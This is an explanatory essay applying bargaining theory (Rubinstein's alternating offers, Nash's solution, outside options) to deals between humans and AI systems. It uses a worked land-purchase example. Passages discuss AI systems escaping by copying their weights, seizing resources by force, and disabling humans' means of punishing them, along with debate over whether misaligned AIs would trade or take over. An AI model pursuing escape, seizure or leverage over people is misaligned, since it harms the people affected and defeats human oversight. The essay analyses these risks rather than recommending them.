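# Patience and Fallback Options in Bargaining Between Humans and AI Systems

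## The bargaining problem between humans and AI systems

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain from an agreement but still have to settle how to divide the gain. Suppose an AI system runs a large enterprise and wants to build on land that has its own power plant, and people own both the land and the plant. Without a deal, the owners could go on farming and selling electricity to the nearby towns, and the enterprise could build on a worse site elsewhere. A deal would leave both better off, because the site is worth far more to the enterprise than to anyone else, but they would still have to agree on a price.

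The amounts in this example are invented and are in billions of dollars of present value. If the two sides agree, the site yields 100. If they don't, the landowners make 20 from crops and electricity, and the enterprise makes 30 on its second-best site. What each side gets without a deal is its *fallback*, and the pair of fallbacks is the *disagreement point*. The fallbacks add up to 50, so the *surplus* from a deal is the remaining 50. Any division that gives the landowners between 20 and 70 leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without a deal.

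Where the price falls inside that range depends on the *bargaining weight*, the fraction of the surplus that each side receives. Write a for the AI side's weight and 1 − a for the human one, S for the total, and d_A and d_H for the two fallbacks. Then:

human payoff = d_H + (1 − a) × (S − d_A − d_H)

John Nash's bargaining solution gives the two sides equal weights in a simple case like this one, so the landowners receive 20 + 25 = 45 and the enterprise receives 30 + 25 = 55. The enterprise receives more, even though the two sides split the surplus evenly, because its fallback option is worth more.

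### Patience, fallback and the power to harm

Much of bargaining theory derives the weight from patience. A party's *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which it values later payoffs less. At 4% a year, 104 next year is worth 100 now. Suppose the landowners discount at 4% and the enterprise at 1%, and the proposed even split would give each side 25 more than its fallback. A year's delay reduces the present value of that gain by about 0.96 for the landowners and 0.25 for the enterprise. The landowners therefore have almost four times as much reason to settle, and the enterprise can use that to hold out for more. Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers gives an exact weight based on the two discount rates. For these rates, if offers follow one another quickly, the enterprise's weight *a* is 0.8. The landowners then get their fallback of 20 plus 10, for a total of 30.

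Patience here means how little a party loses by waiting, which has little to do with temperament. A landowner with a loan to repay in March is impatient in this sense, even if she negotiates calmly.

A good fallback helps in a different way, since a party that can live well without the deal will refuse a poor one. Suppose the towns put up their own solar panels and stop buying electricity, so that the landowners would make only 5 without a deal. The surplus grows from 50 to 65, because an agreement now gains more over having no deal, but the landowners' payoff drops from 30 to 18. In the formula, each unit that people lose from their fallback lowers their final payoff by *a* units, because they recover only 1 − *a* through the larger surplus. So the more patient the AI side is, the more people's payoff depends on their fallback.

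The power to harm differs from a good fallback because it lets one party make the other worse off if they don't reach a deal. Suppose the enterprise could take the site without the landowners' agreement, losing 20 to damage and lost time. Its fallback would then be 80 and the landowners' would be zero. Both sides would still prefer a deal that avoids the damage, but the surplus would be only 20. If the enterprise's bargaining weight is 0.8, the landowners would get 4.

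| Situation | d_H | d_A | Surplus | a | Human payoff | AI payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally patient | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| AI side more patient | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.8 | 30 | 70 |
| Same, and the towns stop buying power | 5 | 30 | 65 | 0.8 | 18 | 82 |
| AI side more patient and able to seize the site | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 96 |

In the last row, the two sides sign a contract without fighting. Both do better than at the disagreement point, since the landowners get 4 instead of nothing and the enterprise gets 96 instead of 80. But the landowners used to make 20 from their farm. Whether both sides gain from a settlement always depends on the alternative it is compared with. When that alternative is seizure, a settlement can be peaceful and formally voluntary but worth almost nothing to the weaker side.

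### Who sits on the AI side

The enterprise in this example keeps what it wins. The term "AI side" refers to a system like this, with its own goals and resources to spend on them. A software agent that bargains for a human owner is a delegate. If shareholders owned the enterprise and an AI ran its negotiations, the shareholders would keep the 55, and the formula would use their discount rate and fallback. The landowners might do just as badly, but what they lost would go to other people, and a government could tax part of it back.

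If owners stop checking the accounts, an AI system acting as their delegate may end up spending the earnings on aims they never chose. The system is then in effect a party to the bargain, because what matters for the formula is who controls the proceeds.

Of the two, only the delegate exists in law today, and ownership by AIs is still a proposal. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to the leading AI laboratories, argues that property rights would lower the risk of a violent robot revolution by giving AIs a reason to hold back. Some legal scholars similarly want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, all of which corporations already have. They think that a right not to be harmed, like the one some animals have, would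 do little for human safety on its own, whereas economic rights would let people and AIs build up a long run of small trades that neither would want to lose.

An AI could also come to hold resources without anyone's permission by escaping, which means copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the data centre and running somewhere else. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes this as one of two strategies that AIs with goals of their own might adopt. The other is to persuade people to give them more autonomy, from permission for particular actions up to the freedom to own property, enter contracts and bring legal claims. The essay expects many people to see either strategy as dangerous and as a sign of misaligned goals.

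An AI system that had escaped would have some fallback even if no one dealt with it. A system that won legal standing could sign contracts that a court would enforce, which an escaped system could not do. That ability would also be useful to the people it contracted with.

### Whether AIs would trade, and on what terms

Matthew Barnett, who has worked with Assadi's company Mechanize, is the best-known defender of the view that AIs will bargain with people and leave them their property. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls it unlikely that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs, whose goals differ from human ones, to campaign for legal rights and then use them, for instance by taking jobs and trading their labour for property. He adds that such AIs may well do people more good than harm, because trade, scale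 and specialisation create wealth.

Barnett argues that even an AI that could take over would do so only if it expected to gain more than it would from trade. An AI that wants paperclips can try to seize the world's steel, or it can earn wages and buy steel. It will choose seizure only if the extra steel is worth the resources and risk involved. War destroys resources that either side could have used, and the attacker may lose. Human weakness would make people easy to defeat, but it would also make them no great threat, so there would be little to gain from defeating them. People also start out with most of the world's capital and could live off it. Barnett thinks AIs would have a selfish reason to respect the property of older owners, too. Each generation of AIs will eventually be obsolete next to its successors, so a norm of robbing the obsolete would put its own property at risk.

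He doesn't claim certainty. In an exchange with one critic, he put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution arrives this century.

Critics have objected to this on two grounds. Some doubt that the bargain would take place at all. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in international relations, to AIs with broadly human capabilities. In that model, fighting destroys value, so some division of the stakes should leave both sides better off than war. Two common explanations for why wars happen anyway are that the sides misjudge each other or that they cannot commit to the terms. The paper argues that both problems are especially likely between AIs and people, in part because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

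The land case shows how each failure would work. Seizure costs the enterprise 20, so it will pay the landowners up to 20 to avoid it. If they wrongly believe that seizure would cost the enterprise 40, they may insist on 30, and the enterprise will fight even though a lower price would have suited both sides. If both sides instead know the true figure, they might settle on 10, payable over many years. But if the enterprise then grows stronger and the cost of seizure falls from 20 to 5, it would rather take the site than keep paying 10. Landowners who foresee this have no reason to trust the contract. Barnett replies to such worries that the conditions for rational wars are unlikely to apply between people and AIs. That conclusion seems hasty for commitment in particular, since an AI's capabilities could expand a great deal during a single agreement.

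Other critics grant that AIs would negotiate, but object to the terms people would get. People would accept almost anything over extermination, and an AI that could exterminate them would concede no more than it would lose by doing so. That loss limits what people could get, just as 20 was the limit for the landowners, and it doesn't depend on what people need to live. Barnett has suggested that people might do well even with a tiny share of a vast future economy, and 0.01% was the figure under discussion, as an illustration rather than his forecast. But the settlement would have to feed people in its first years, before that economy exists. Even at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would take up around six million square kilometres, or roughly 4% of the world's land, which is some 400 times as much as 0.01%. Agriculture now uses about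 a third of all land. An AI that planned to expand might also want that land most at the start, when each delay to its growth compounds.

This second objection leaves Barnett's main claim standing. The waste of war is a reason to expect that both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting, but it doesn't determine the terms. His argument is reassuring for people only if AIs keep bargaining within the law, where an owner who refuses a deal keeps the farm. In the land case, that is the difference between 30 and 4. The main question is whether property law would still bind AIs once they were strong enough to ignore it. One sceptic of Barnett's argument pointed out that those with armed force have often taken wealth from those who had it. Another worried that, conversely, human governments would be tempted to take AIs' capital if AIs could own property but not vote, and then gathered 95%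 of the world's capital within a few years.

### An early exchange about discount rates

The idea that an AI's patience might itself be dangerous is older than today's language models. In an early exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one participant asked another whether he had thought through a discount rate of 1%, suggesting that almost the entire future of the universe would go to those with lower rates. The other writer had, and he concluded that people should build AIs with a steep discount rate, because market incentives can hardly restrain an agent that barely discounts the future.

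Another participant found the whole approach odd, and argued that if people relied on markets to control a machine, the machine would soon hold all the resources and people would have nothing left to bargain with. The participant thought it more sensible to program the machine to want the right things. The first writer answered that a machine that steeply discounted the future wouldn't accumulate resources, since it would rather spend them now than invest them.

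He was right on that narrow point, and the effect can be large. Suppose two owners start with 100 each and earn 5% a year. If one spends the income and the other reinvests all of it, then after fifty years the spender still has 100 and the saver has about 1,150, so the spender's share of their joint wealth has fallen from half to 8%. Patience of this kind would increase the AI side's weight in a single negotiation and also improve its fallback from one negotiation to the next.

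His opponent objected more broadly that power mattered more than discount rates, and that a machine strong enough to get its way would do so whatever the discount rate. The first writer replied that programming the machine's goals was not a complete answer either, because people's wishes change and they will want a way to steer a machine they have already built. He proposed giving AIs a taste for things that only humans can provide. His opponent doubted that such leverage would last, since a superintelligence that people punished would soon find a way to take away their means of punishing it.

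The land case supports the worry about power. If the enterprise has the same discount rate as the landowners but can still seize the site, the landowners get 10. Even if the enterprise were so impatient that the landowners captured the whole surplus, they would get 20, which is what they earned from the farm and the power plant before the enterprise arrived.

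## How differences in patience divide the surplus

The enterprise's weight of 0.8 in the land case comes from a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Economists had long tended to attribute the division of a gain to "bargaining ability", a vague idea they left to psychology. John Nash replaced it with the bargainers' attitudes to risk, and Rubinstein then showed that their attitudes to time could determine the division too. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that the division in Rubinstein's game depends only on how patient each player is.

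### The game of alternating offers

Two players have a surplus to divide, and neither gets anything until they agree. The first player proposes a division. If the second accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, one round passes and he makes a counteroffer, which the first player can accept or refuse. They can alternate offers forever, and nothing binds either player to an earlier offer.

A player who refuses an offer loses only time. A player's *discount factor*, δ, is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains if the payoff arrives one round later. If a round lasts a year, the landowners' discount rate of 4% gives them a discount factor of about 0.962, and the enterprise's rate of 1% gives it a factor of about 0.990.

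If players could make any threat they liked, this game could end in any division. Suppose the enterprise announces that it will refuse anything below 95% of the surplus. Landowners who believe this can do no better than offer 95%. But if they offered 94.5% anyway, the enterprise would accept, because refusing would get it at best 95% in a year, which is worth about 94.1% today. The threat was a bluff. Rubinstein therefore looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that each player would still want to follow at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. *Binding Agreements I*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2006), calls the game a beautiful example of how subgame perfection restricts the possible outcomes.

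To find the equilibrium, let x be the first player's share when she makes the offer, and y the second player's share when he makes it. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other side could get by refusing, and an offer of less would fail. So each offer leaves the other player indifferent between accepting now and making a counteroffer one round later:

1 − x = δ2 × y

1 − y = δ1 × x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ2 × (1 − δ1 × x), and so

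x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1 × δ2)

With one offer a year, the enterprise gets 80.2% of the surplus if it goes first, leaving 19.8% for the landowners. If the landowners go first, they get 20.6%.

The players agree in the first round. Delay would waste part of the surplus, and a proposer can always make an offer worth exactly as much to the other side as waiting, then keep what delay would have wasted. How much each side would lose by waiting still determines how they divide the surplus.

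It's less obvious that there is only one such equilibrium. Rubinstein's proof is difficult, and Rasmusen (2001) points readers to an easier one by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Suppose there were several equilibria. Let m be the least the first player gets in any of them when she proposes, and M the most the second player gets in any of them when he proposes.

- The second player can't hope for more than δ2 × M by refusing, so he accepts any offer above that. The first player therefore gets at least 1 − δ2 × M, which means that m ≥ 1 − δ2 × M.
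- When the second player proposes, the first can refuse and be sure of δ1 × m. That leaves him at most the rest, so M ≤ 1 − δ1 × m.

Together these give m ≥ (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1 × δ2). The same argument with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that she can get no more than this, so her best and worst equilibria give her the same share.

When bargaining has a deadline, the split approaches the no-deadline split as the number of rounds grows. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9. If there is only one round, the first player proposes and takes everything. If there are two, the second player could take everything in the last round, so the first must offer him 90% and keeps 10%. She keeps 91% with three rounds and about 18% with four. These swings shrink as rounds are added. She keeps 52.4% with fifty rounds and 52.9% with fifty-one, on either side of the 52.6% she gets with no deadline.

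### When offers follow one another quickly

The advantage of going first comes from the length of the round, because the other side has to wait that long before it can reply. To remove the advantage, let the time between offers shrink. Write r_A and r_H for the yearly discount rates of the AI side and the human side, and Δ for the length of a round in years. Then δ = e^(−rΔ) for each side. When Δ is small, 1 − δ is close to rΔ, and 1 − δ_A × δ_H is close to (r_A + r_H)Δ. If the human side goes first, its share is therefore close to r_AΔ / (r_A + r_H)Δ. The Δ cancels, which leaves

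human share = r_A / (r_A + r_H)

The limit is the same if the AI side goes first. This share is the human bargaining weight, 1 − a.

Suppose people discount at 5% a year and an AI system at 0.5%. The human share of the surplus is then 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%. If the AI system's rate is 0.05%, the human share drops to about 1%. In the land case, where the surplus is 50 billion dollars, the landowners would get about 4.5 billion at the higher AI rate and 0.5 billion at the lower one. Once the AI system is much more patient than people, each tenfold fall in its discount rate cuts the human share almost tenfold.

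The split depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Rates of 50% for people and 5% for the AI system would also give people 9%. If people could halve their original rate from 5% to 2.5%, their share would rise to about 17%.

The division makes each side lose the same amount per year of delay. With 9% of the surplus, the human side loses 5% of its share each year, while the AI side loses 0.5% of the remaining 91%. Both losses are about 0.45% of the whole surplus. If the human side had a larger share, it would lose more by waiting than the AI side would, and the AI side could press it to give some up. Even a very impatient side gets something, because with too small a share it would lose so little by waiting that it could hold out for more.

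That protection disappears if delay costs each side a fixed sum, a case Rubinstein also analysed. Suppose the talks cost the landowners 1.1 million dollars a month in lawyers' fees and the enterprise 1 million. If the enterprise goes first, it gets the entire surplus. If the landowners go first, they get only what one round of delay costs the enterprise. The landowners' fees stay the same however small their share becomes, so they never reach a point where they can comfortably stop conceding. People who have to pay rent and buy food while they negotiate bear these fixed costs as well as ordinary discounting, so 9% may be too optimistic.

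The formula also assumes that twice the money is worth twice as much to each side. Extra money usually matters less to people the more they have. If the landowners' satisfaction rises with the square root of their payoff, losing 5% of their satisfaction is the same as losing about 10% of the money. They then bargain as though their discount rate were 10%, and their share falls from 9% to just under 5%.

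### The speed of counteroffers

So far both sides have taken equally long to reply. But an AI system might work out a counteroffer in a minute, while a landowners' association needs a day to meet and vote. Suppose either side can accept an offer at once but needs its own time, D, to make a counteroffer after refusing. When the landowners refuse, the deal then waits for D_H, and when the AI side refuses, it waits for D_A. The two indifference conditions keep their form, with δ_H = e^(−r_H × D_H) and δ_A = e^(−r_A × D_A). If both delays are short, the human share tends to

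r_A × D_A / (r_A × D_A + r_H × D_H)

A slow reply has the same effect as a high discount rate. If both sides have the same discount rate, but people take a day to reply and the AI system takes a minute, the people get 1/1,441 of the surplus, or about 0.07%.

Even a one-day delay is expensive in a large deal. Suppose each side expects 25 billion dollars and discounts at 5% a year. A day's delay costs each side about 3.4 million dollars, and a minute's delay about 2,400. The AI side therefore loses very little by refusing an offer and making its own a minute later. The landowners have to offer it nearly everything it could get by doing so, while the AI side only has to match the very little they could get from their next offer. Binmore and colleagues point out that in models where one side makes all the offers, that side has all the bargaining power. A side that can reply within a minute comes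 close to that position.

If both sides are equally patient, a rule that makes each wait a day before any counteroffer would restore the human share to half. If the AI side is ten times as patient, with a discount rate of 0.5% against 5% for people, people get about 0.007% of the surplus without the rule and 9% with it. To give people half, the rule would have to make the AI side wait ten days for each day that people take. People could instead speed up their replies by letting a software agent negotiate for them, provided that it pursues their interests.

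When players know each other's preferences and can choose how long to wait before a counteroffer, each waits as little as the rules allow, so the AI side wouldn't choose to slow down.

The calculation fails for small deals. Binmore and colleagues show that if the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because one round of delay costs less than the smallest amount they can bargain over. The same problem arises when two software agents that reply within a minute divide a surplus of 50,000 dollars. At 5% a year, a minute's delay costs less than half a cent, even for a side that expects the entire sum. The theory can't predict the division in such cases, so the speed result is most credible for deals large enough that a minute's delay has a noticeable cost.

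### A shared risk of breakdown

Talks can also break down permanently before the two sides reach a deal. Muthoo (2009), in *Risk of Breakdown*, gives the example of negotiators who get fed up as the talks drag on and walk out at an unpredictable moment. An outside event, such as a new law that forbids the project, could have the same effect. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, treat this risk as a reason to settle that is separate from impatience.

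Both reasons can operate together. A payoff a year away is worth less because it comes later, and less again because it may never come. If the breakdown risk is λ a year and both sides get nothing after a breakdown, each side bargains as though λ were added to its discount rate:

human share = (r_A + λ) / (r_A + r_H + 2λ)

With r_H at 5%, the human shares are as follows.

| Breakdown risk per year | Human share, r_A = 0.5% | Human share, r_A = 0.05% |
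|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

At a breakdown risk of 10% a year, people's share rises from 9% to about 41%. The two sides now bargain as if they had discount rates of 15% and 10.5%, so the difference in patience matters much less. Making the AI side another ten times as patient lowers people's share by only about one percentage point. Rasmusen explains, in a related model, that the side with the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. If people were getting 9%, the AI side would lose ten times as much from a breakdown as people would.

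In this model the two sides agree at once, so the loss they risk never happens. The risk helps people only if it threatens the AI side's gain as well as theirs. Suppose the landowners face a 10% yearly risk of losing their title to the land, and the enterprise could then get the same deal from the new owners. Only the landowners bear this risk, and it makes them more impatient, so their share drops to about 3%.

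A shared risk that the talks will end also does little for a slow negotiator if it builds up over time, since most of that time passes while the slow side prepares its replies. For example, say that risk is 10% a year, people have a yearly discount rate of 5% and take a day to reply, and the AI side has a rate of 0.5% and takes a minute. People then get only about 0.05% of the surplus. If each refusal instead carries a 0.1% chance of ending the talks, whoever makes it, people get about 47%, because an AI side that can refuse a thousand offers a day then risks losing everything each time.

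### What the result depends on

Rubinstein's result depends on complete information, a fixed total, fallbacks of zero and neither side being able to commit itself. It also covers only a single deal, but this limit matters less because patience also increases a player's share when two parties bargain repeatedly. *Patience in repeated bargaining* proves this, correcting a result in Muthoo's textbook.

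If one side can commit to a demand, the formula no longer applies, and any division is possible again, whatever the discount rates. If the landowners could bind themselves to refuse anything below 60% of the surplus, the enterprise would do best to take the remaining 40%. If the enterprise could bind itself first, it could demand 95%, and the landowners would do best to take 5%. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often bind themselves in this way. A negotiator can call an offer final, but the other side can ignore that claim if she would gain by making another offer.

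If the total is fixed, the surplus is the same size whenever the two sides agree, and a later deal is worth less only because of discounting. If the surplus shrinks by 2% a year, both sides have more reason to hurry, and the effect is the same as that of a 2% breakdown risk. With discount rates of 5% for the human and 0.5% for the AI side, the human share then rises to about 26%. If the surplus grows by 0.4% a year, the AI side loses almost nothing by waiting, and the human share falls to about 2%. If it grows by 1% a year, the AI side would rather have the same fraction of the surplus later than now, and Rubinstein's theorem no longer applies. In a growing economy, a very patient AI side therefore has little reason to settle early, and people who need the money now might have to pay it to sign.

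Fallbacks of zero rule out any income during the talks, but the landowners can go on earning from farming and selling electricity. They might also put pressure on the enterprise, for example by cutting off power to a site it already runs. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let each side's income during a disagreement depend on what both sides do in the meantime. They find that the game can then have several equilibria, so the two discount rates no longer determine a single price.

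### When patience is private

Complete information is perhaps the least realistic assumption for a deal with an AI system, because people can't determine its discount rate from its code. Rubinstein studied this problem in 1985 with a game in which each round of delay costs the players fixed sums, and one player knows her own cost while the other has to guess it.

Suppose the surplus is 100 and the players make one offer a month. Everyone knows that each month of delay costs the landowners 2. It costs the enterprise either 3, which makes it the weaker side, or 1, which makes it the stronger, and only the enterprise knows which. The landowners make the first offer. If the enterprise refuses and makes a counteroffer that would benefit a strong enterprise but not a weak one, the landowners conclude that it is strong.

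If the landowners are more than 80% sure that the enterprise is weak, they demand everything. A weak enterprise accepts and gets nothing, while a strong one refuses and makes a counteroffer a month later that keeps 3 for itself, just too little to repay a weak enterprise for the wait. But if the landowners put the chance of weakness below 60%, they settle at once for 1 and the enterprise gets 99, even if it is weak. A weak enterprise can therefore get nothing or almost everything depending on what the landowners believe, which shows why an impatient bargainer would want to look patient. The jump is this extreme because the model uses fixed costs.

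A strong enterprise can prove its strength by waiting. Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied a version of this game in which a player who refuses an offer can choose how long to wait before making a counteroffer. If the landowners are more than 80% sure that the enterprise is weak, they again demand everything. A strong enterprise refuses, waits about 33 months, and then offers them nothing, which they accept. The delay reduces the value of the 100 it wins by about 33. A weak enterprise would lose the entire 100 by waiting that long, so it has no reason to try.

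Agreement is no longer immediate in this version, and allowing quicker offers doesn't shorten the wait. The delay hurts the landowners too, and any risk of breakdown has time to become substantial. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) suggests that, apart from uncertainty about the other side, bargainers may also stall because they forget their own earlier moves. Such forgetting can easily happen when the "player" is an organisation whose members communicate badly.

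The numbers in these examples are less reliable than the 9% of the basic model, because games with private information usually have many equilibria, and picking one requires an assumption about what players believe after an unexpected move. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues called a proper theory of such bargaining the most pressing challenge in their field. There is more support for the direction of the effect. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) cites a line of theoretical work on the advantage of seeming patient, though the effect of patience in the paper's own laboratory experiment averaged less than 3.5% of the total. The paper adds that patience also helps in models of reputation such as the one Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, in which each side may be a stubborn type that never lowers its demand. An ordinary bargainer can gain by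 pretending to be stubborn, and a side that loses little by waiting can keep up the pretence more easily.

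## What each side gets without a deal

Patience determines the bargaining weight, but the weight applies only to the surplus, whose size depends on what each side could get without the other. The standard way to account for these fallbacks comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), published more than thirty years before Rubinstein's game. Nash left out the sequence of offers. He listed conditions that an agreement between two rational and equally skilled bargainers should meet, and proved that only one agreement meets them all.

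### Nash's four conditions

Nash described each side's satisfaction by a number, its *utility*, which he built from its choices between gambles, and he set the utility of having no deal at zero. His conditions, or axioms, are these:

- *Efficiency.* The two sides don't settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both.
- *Symmetry.* If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
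- *Scale invariance.* Measuring one side's utility in different units doesn't change the deal.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some of the deals that the two sides passed over become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

The only deal that meets all four conditions is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. We can choose units of utility so that each side gains 1 from this deal. No other deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two sides could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one, and the product of their expected gains would be above 1. We can therefore add imaginary deals, none with gains that add up to more than 2, until the two sides' positions are identical. By symmetry and efficiency, the two sides then choose the deal that gives each of them 1. By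 the last condition, removing the imaginary deals doesn't change that choice.

In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, can barter but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, a larger total but a product of only 56. Bill gives up the ball because he has no other way to compensate Jack for the pen.

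The oddity disappears if the utilities are dollars. The two men could then give each object to whoever values it more, for a total gain of $18, and use a cash payment to split the gain into $9 each. When money is worth the same to both sides, Nash's solution always gives them equal profits.

The 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither side can affect the other without the other's consent, so a case where one side can threaten to seize the land needs a different disagreement point.

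### The payoff formula

Symmetry reflects Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill. Without it, the two sides can have unequal weights, and the solution maximises

(u_A − d_A)^a × (u_H − d_H)^(1 − a)

where u_A and u_H are the two payoffs. Suppose the two sides divide a fixed sum S that they can transfer freely, so that u_A = S − u_H. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

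(1 − a) / (u_H − d_H) = a / (u_A − d_A)

The two gains are therefore in the ratio of the two weights. Since they also add up to the surplus, people gain 1 − a of it, which gives the formula from the land case:

u_H = d_H + (1 − a) × (S − d_A − d_H)

Suppose the enterprise in the land case finds a better second site, worth 60, while the farm and the power plant now yield only 10. The total from a deal is still 100. The table compares this case with one in which the landowners have no fallback.

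| d_H | d_A | Surplus | Human payoff, a = 0.5 | Human payoff, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 13 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 4 |

Losing a fallback of 10 costs the landowners 5 if the two sides are equally patient, and 9 if the enterprise has a weight of 0.9. A rearrangement of the formula shows where these figures come from:

u_H = a × d_H + (1 − a) × (S − d_A)

Adding one unit to the total therefore raises the human payoff by only 1 − *a*, while adding one unit to the human fallback raises it by *a*. At a weight of 0.9, people would gain as much from one extra unit of fallback as from nine extra units of joint output. If the deal's output rose to 110, the landowners would get 14 instead of 13, but they would get 22 if the farm yielded 20 instead of 10.

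The AI side's fallback, by contrast, matters less to people as *a* rises. If the second site were worth 80 instead of 60, the landowners' payoff would drop from 25 to 15 with equal weights, but only from 13 to 11 with a weight of 0.9, because their share of the surplus was already small. As *a* approaches 1, the human payoff approaches d_H, however large the gains from the deal.

### How offers and counteroffers lead to Nash's solution

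Nash's conditions describe an agreement but do not explain how two self-interested parties would reach it. Binmore and colleagues showed in 1986 that the alternating-offers game can lead to Nash's solution. If the parties are impatient, the outcome approaches that solution as the delay between offers becomes very small. If each refusal risks a breakdown, the outcome approaches it as that risk becomes very small.

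The reason is easiest to follow in the version where a refusal ends the talks with probability p. As in Rubinstein's game, each offer leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and refusing, so a side that responds gains 1 − p times what it would gain as the proposer. When the landowners propose instead of the enterprise, the enterprise's gain shrinks by that factor and the landowners' gain grows by the same factor, so the product of the two gains stays the same. The two deals, one for each proposer, must therefore lie on either side of the deal with the largest product, and they approach it as p falls. With a surplus of 30 and p at 10%, the proposer gains about 15.8 and the other side about 14.2. With p at 1%, each gains within 0.1 of 15.

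When the two sides are impatient, delay shrinks their gains by different factors, and the quantity that stays the same is the product of the AI side's gain raised to the power 1/r_A and the human side's gain raised to the power 1/r_H. These exponents are the bargaining weights before scaling. If r_A is 0.5% and r_H is 5%, the exponents are 200 and 20, so *a* is 200/220, or 10/11, as in Rubinstein's formula.

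Nash reached the same result differently in 1953, using a model that Binmore and colleagues describe in their 1989 survey. Each side makes a single binding demand without knowing exactly how much there is to divide. If the demands add up to more than is available, both sides get only their fallbacks. When the sides are dividing money, asking for one more dollar adds the same risk of failure whichever side does it, but the side that stands to gain more over its fallback has more to lose. The two demands are therefore stable only when both sides stand to gain the same amount.

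### Three meanings of "no deal"

The two versions of the game use different disagreement points in the payoff formula. Each side's fallback is what it gets after the talks collapse if there is a risk of breakdown, or what it gets if the two sides never agree if impatience is the only pressure. A side may also choose to leave, which affects the division in a third way.

Muthoo's *Inside Options* uses the sale of a house to distinguish two kinds of fallback. The owner can live in the house while she haggles with a buyer, which gives her an *inside option*. If she could sell to someone else, she would also have an *outside option*, which she could take only by ending the talks. A payoff after breakdown is what each side gets if an outside event ends the talks, whether or not either side wants them to end.

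The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula that combines impatience with breakdown. Suppose a side has a yearly discount rate r, the breakdown risk is λ a year, and the side gets b after a breakdown but nothing during the talks. Its fallback is then

λ × b / (λ + r)

and its bargaining weight is proportional to 1 / (λ + r). The fallback is less than b because the breakdown may be years away. If the side also earns g a year for as long as the talks last, the same reasoning gives (g + λ × b) / (λ + r).

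The farm and the power plant earn money both during the talks and after a breakdown. If that income has a present value of 10, then g is r × 10 and b is 10, so the fallback is 10 whatever the breakdown risk. The second site is different because the enterprise can't start building there until it gives up on the first. The table shows the landowners' payoff when they discount at 5% and the enterprise at 0.5%. In the last column, the landowners have to leave the fields and the plant idle until the talks end.

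| Breakdown risk per year | Value of the second site as a fallback | Human payoff, farm and plant running | Human payoff, farm and plant idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 40.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 57.1 | 23.5 | 21.6 |
| 50% | 59.4 | 24.6 | 24.2 |

Patience therefore affects how much each side's fallback counts, as well as the weight. At a breakdown risk of 1%, the patient enterprise can count two thirds of the value of its second site, while the landowners can count only a sixth of what an idle farm would earn them later. Income that people can live on during the talks is worth more to them than the same income starting after the talks fail, and the difference is greatest when the talks could last a long time.

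### When an outside option changes the split

So far neither side could choose to leave. Suppose there is no breakdown risk, the landowners' income of 10 continues during the talks, and the enterprise can leave for its second site after refusing any offer. The enterprise's weight is 0.9. If it couldn't leave, it would get 81 and the landowners 19.

A second site worth 60 doesn't change this. The enterprise could threaten to go there unless the landowners lowered their price, but the landowners could safely ignore the threat, since the enterprise would be giving up 81 for 60. If the second site is worth 85, the threat is believable, and the landowners have to offer 85 to keep the enterprise from leaving, which leaves them 15. They needn't offer more, because the enterprise would get no more than 85 by leaving. If the second site is worth more than 90, there is no deal, because the farm and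 a plant on the second site are together worth more than 100.

Economists call this the *outside option principle*. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its owner would get by continuing to bargain. If it is, the owner gets exactly that value and the other side gets the rest. If the enterprise had been no more patient than the landowners, it would have got only 45 by bargaining, so a site worth 60 would have raised its payoff to 60.

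This also changes the original land case, where the second site was worth 30, the landowners' income was worth 20, and the enterprise had a weight of 0.8. Subtracting both values in full left the landowners with 30, which is right if the enterprise can earn money from the second site while it negotiates. If it has to leave the talks first, the site is only an outside option, and the landowners get 20 plus a fifth of the remaining 80, or 36.

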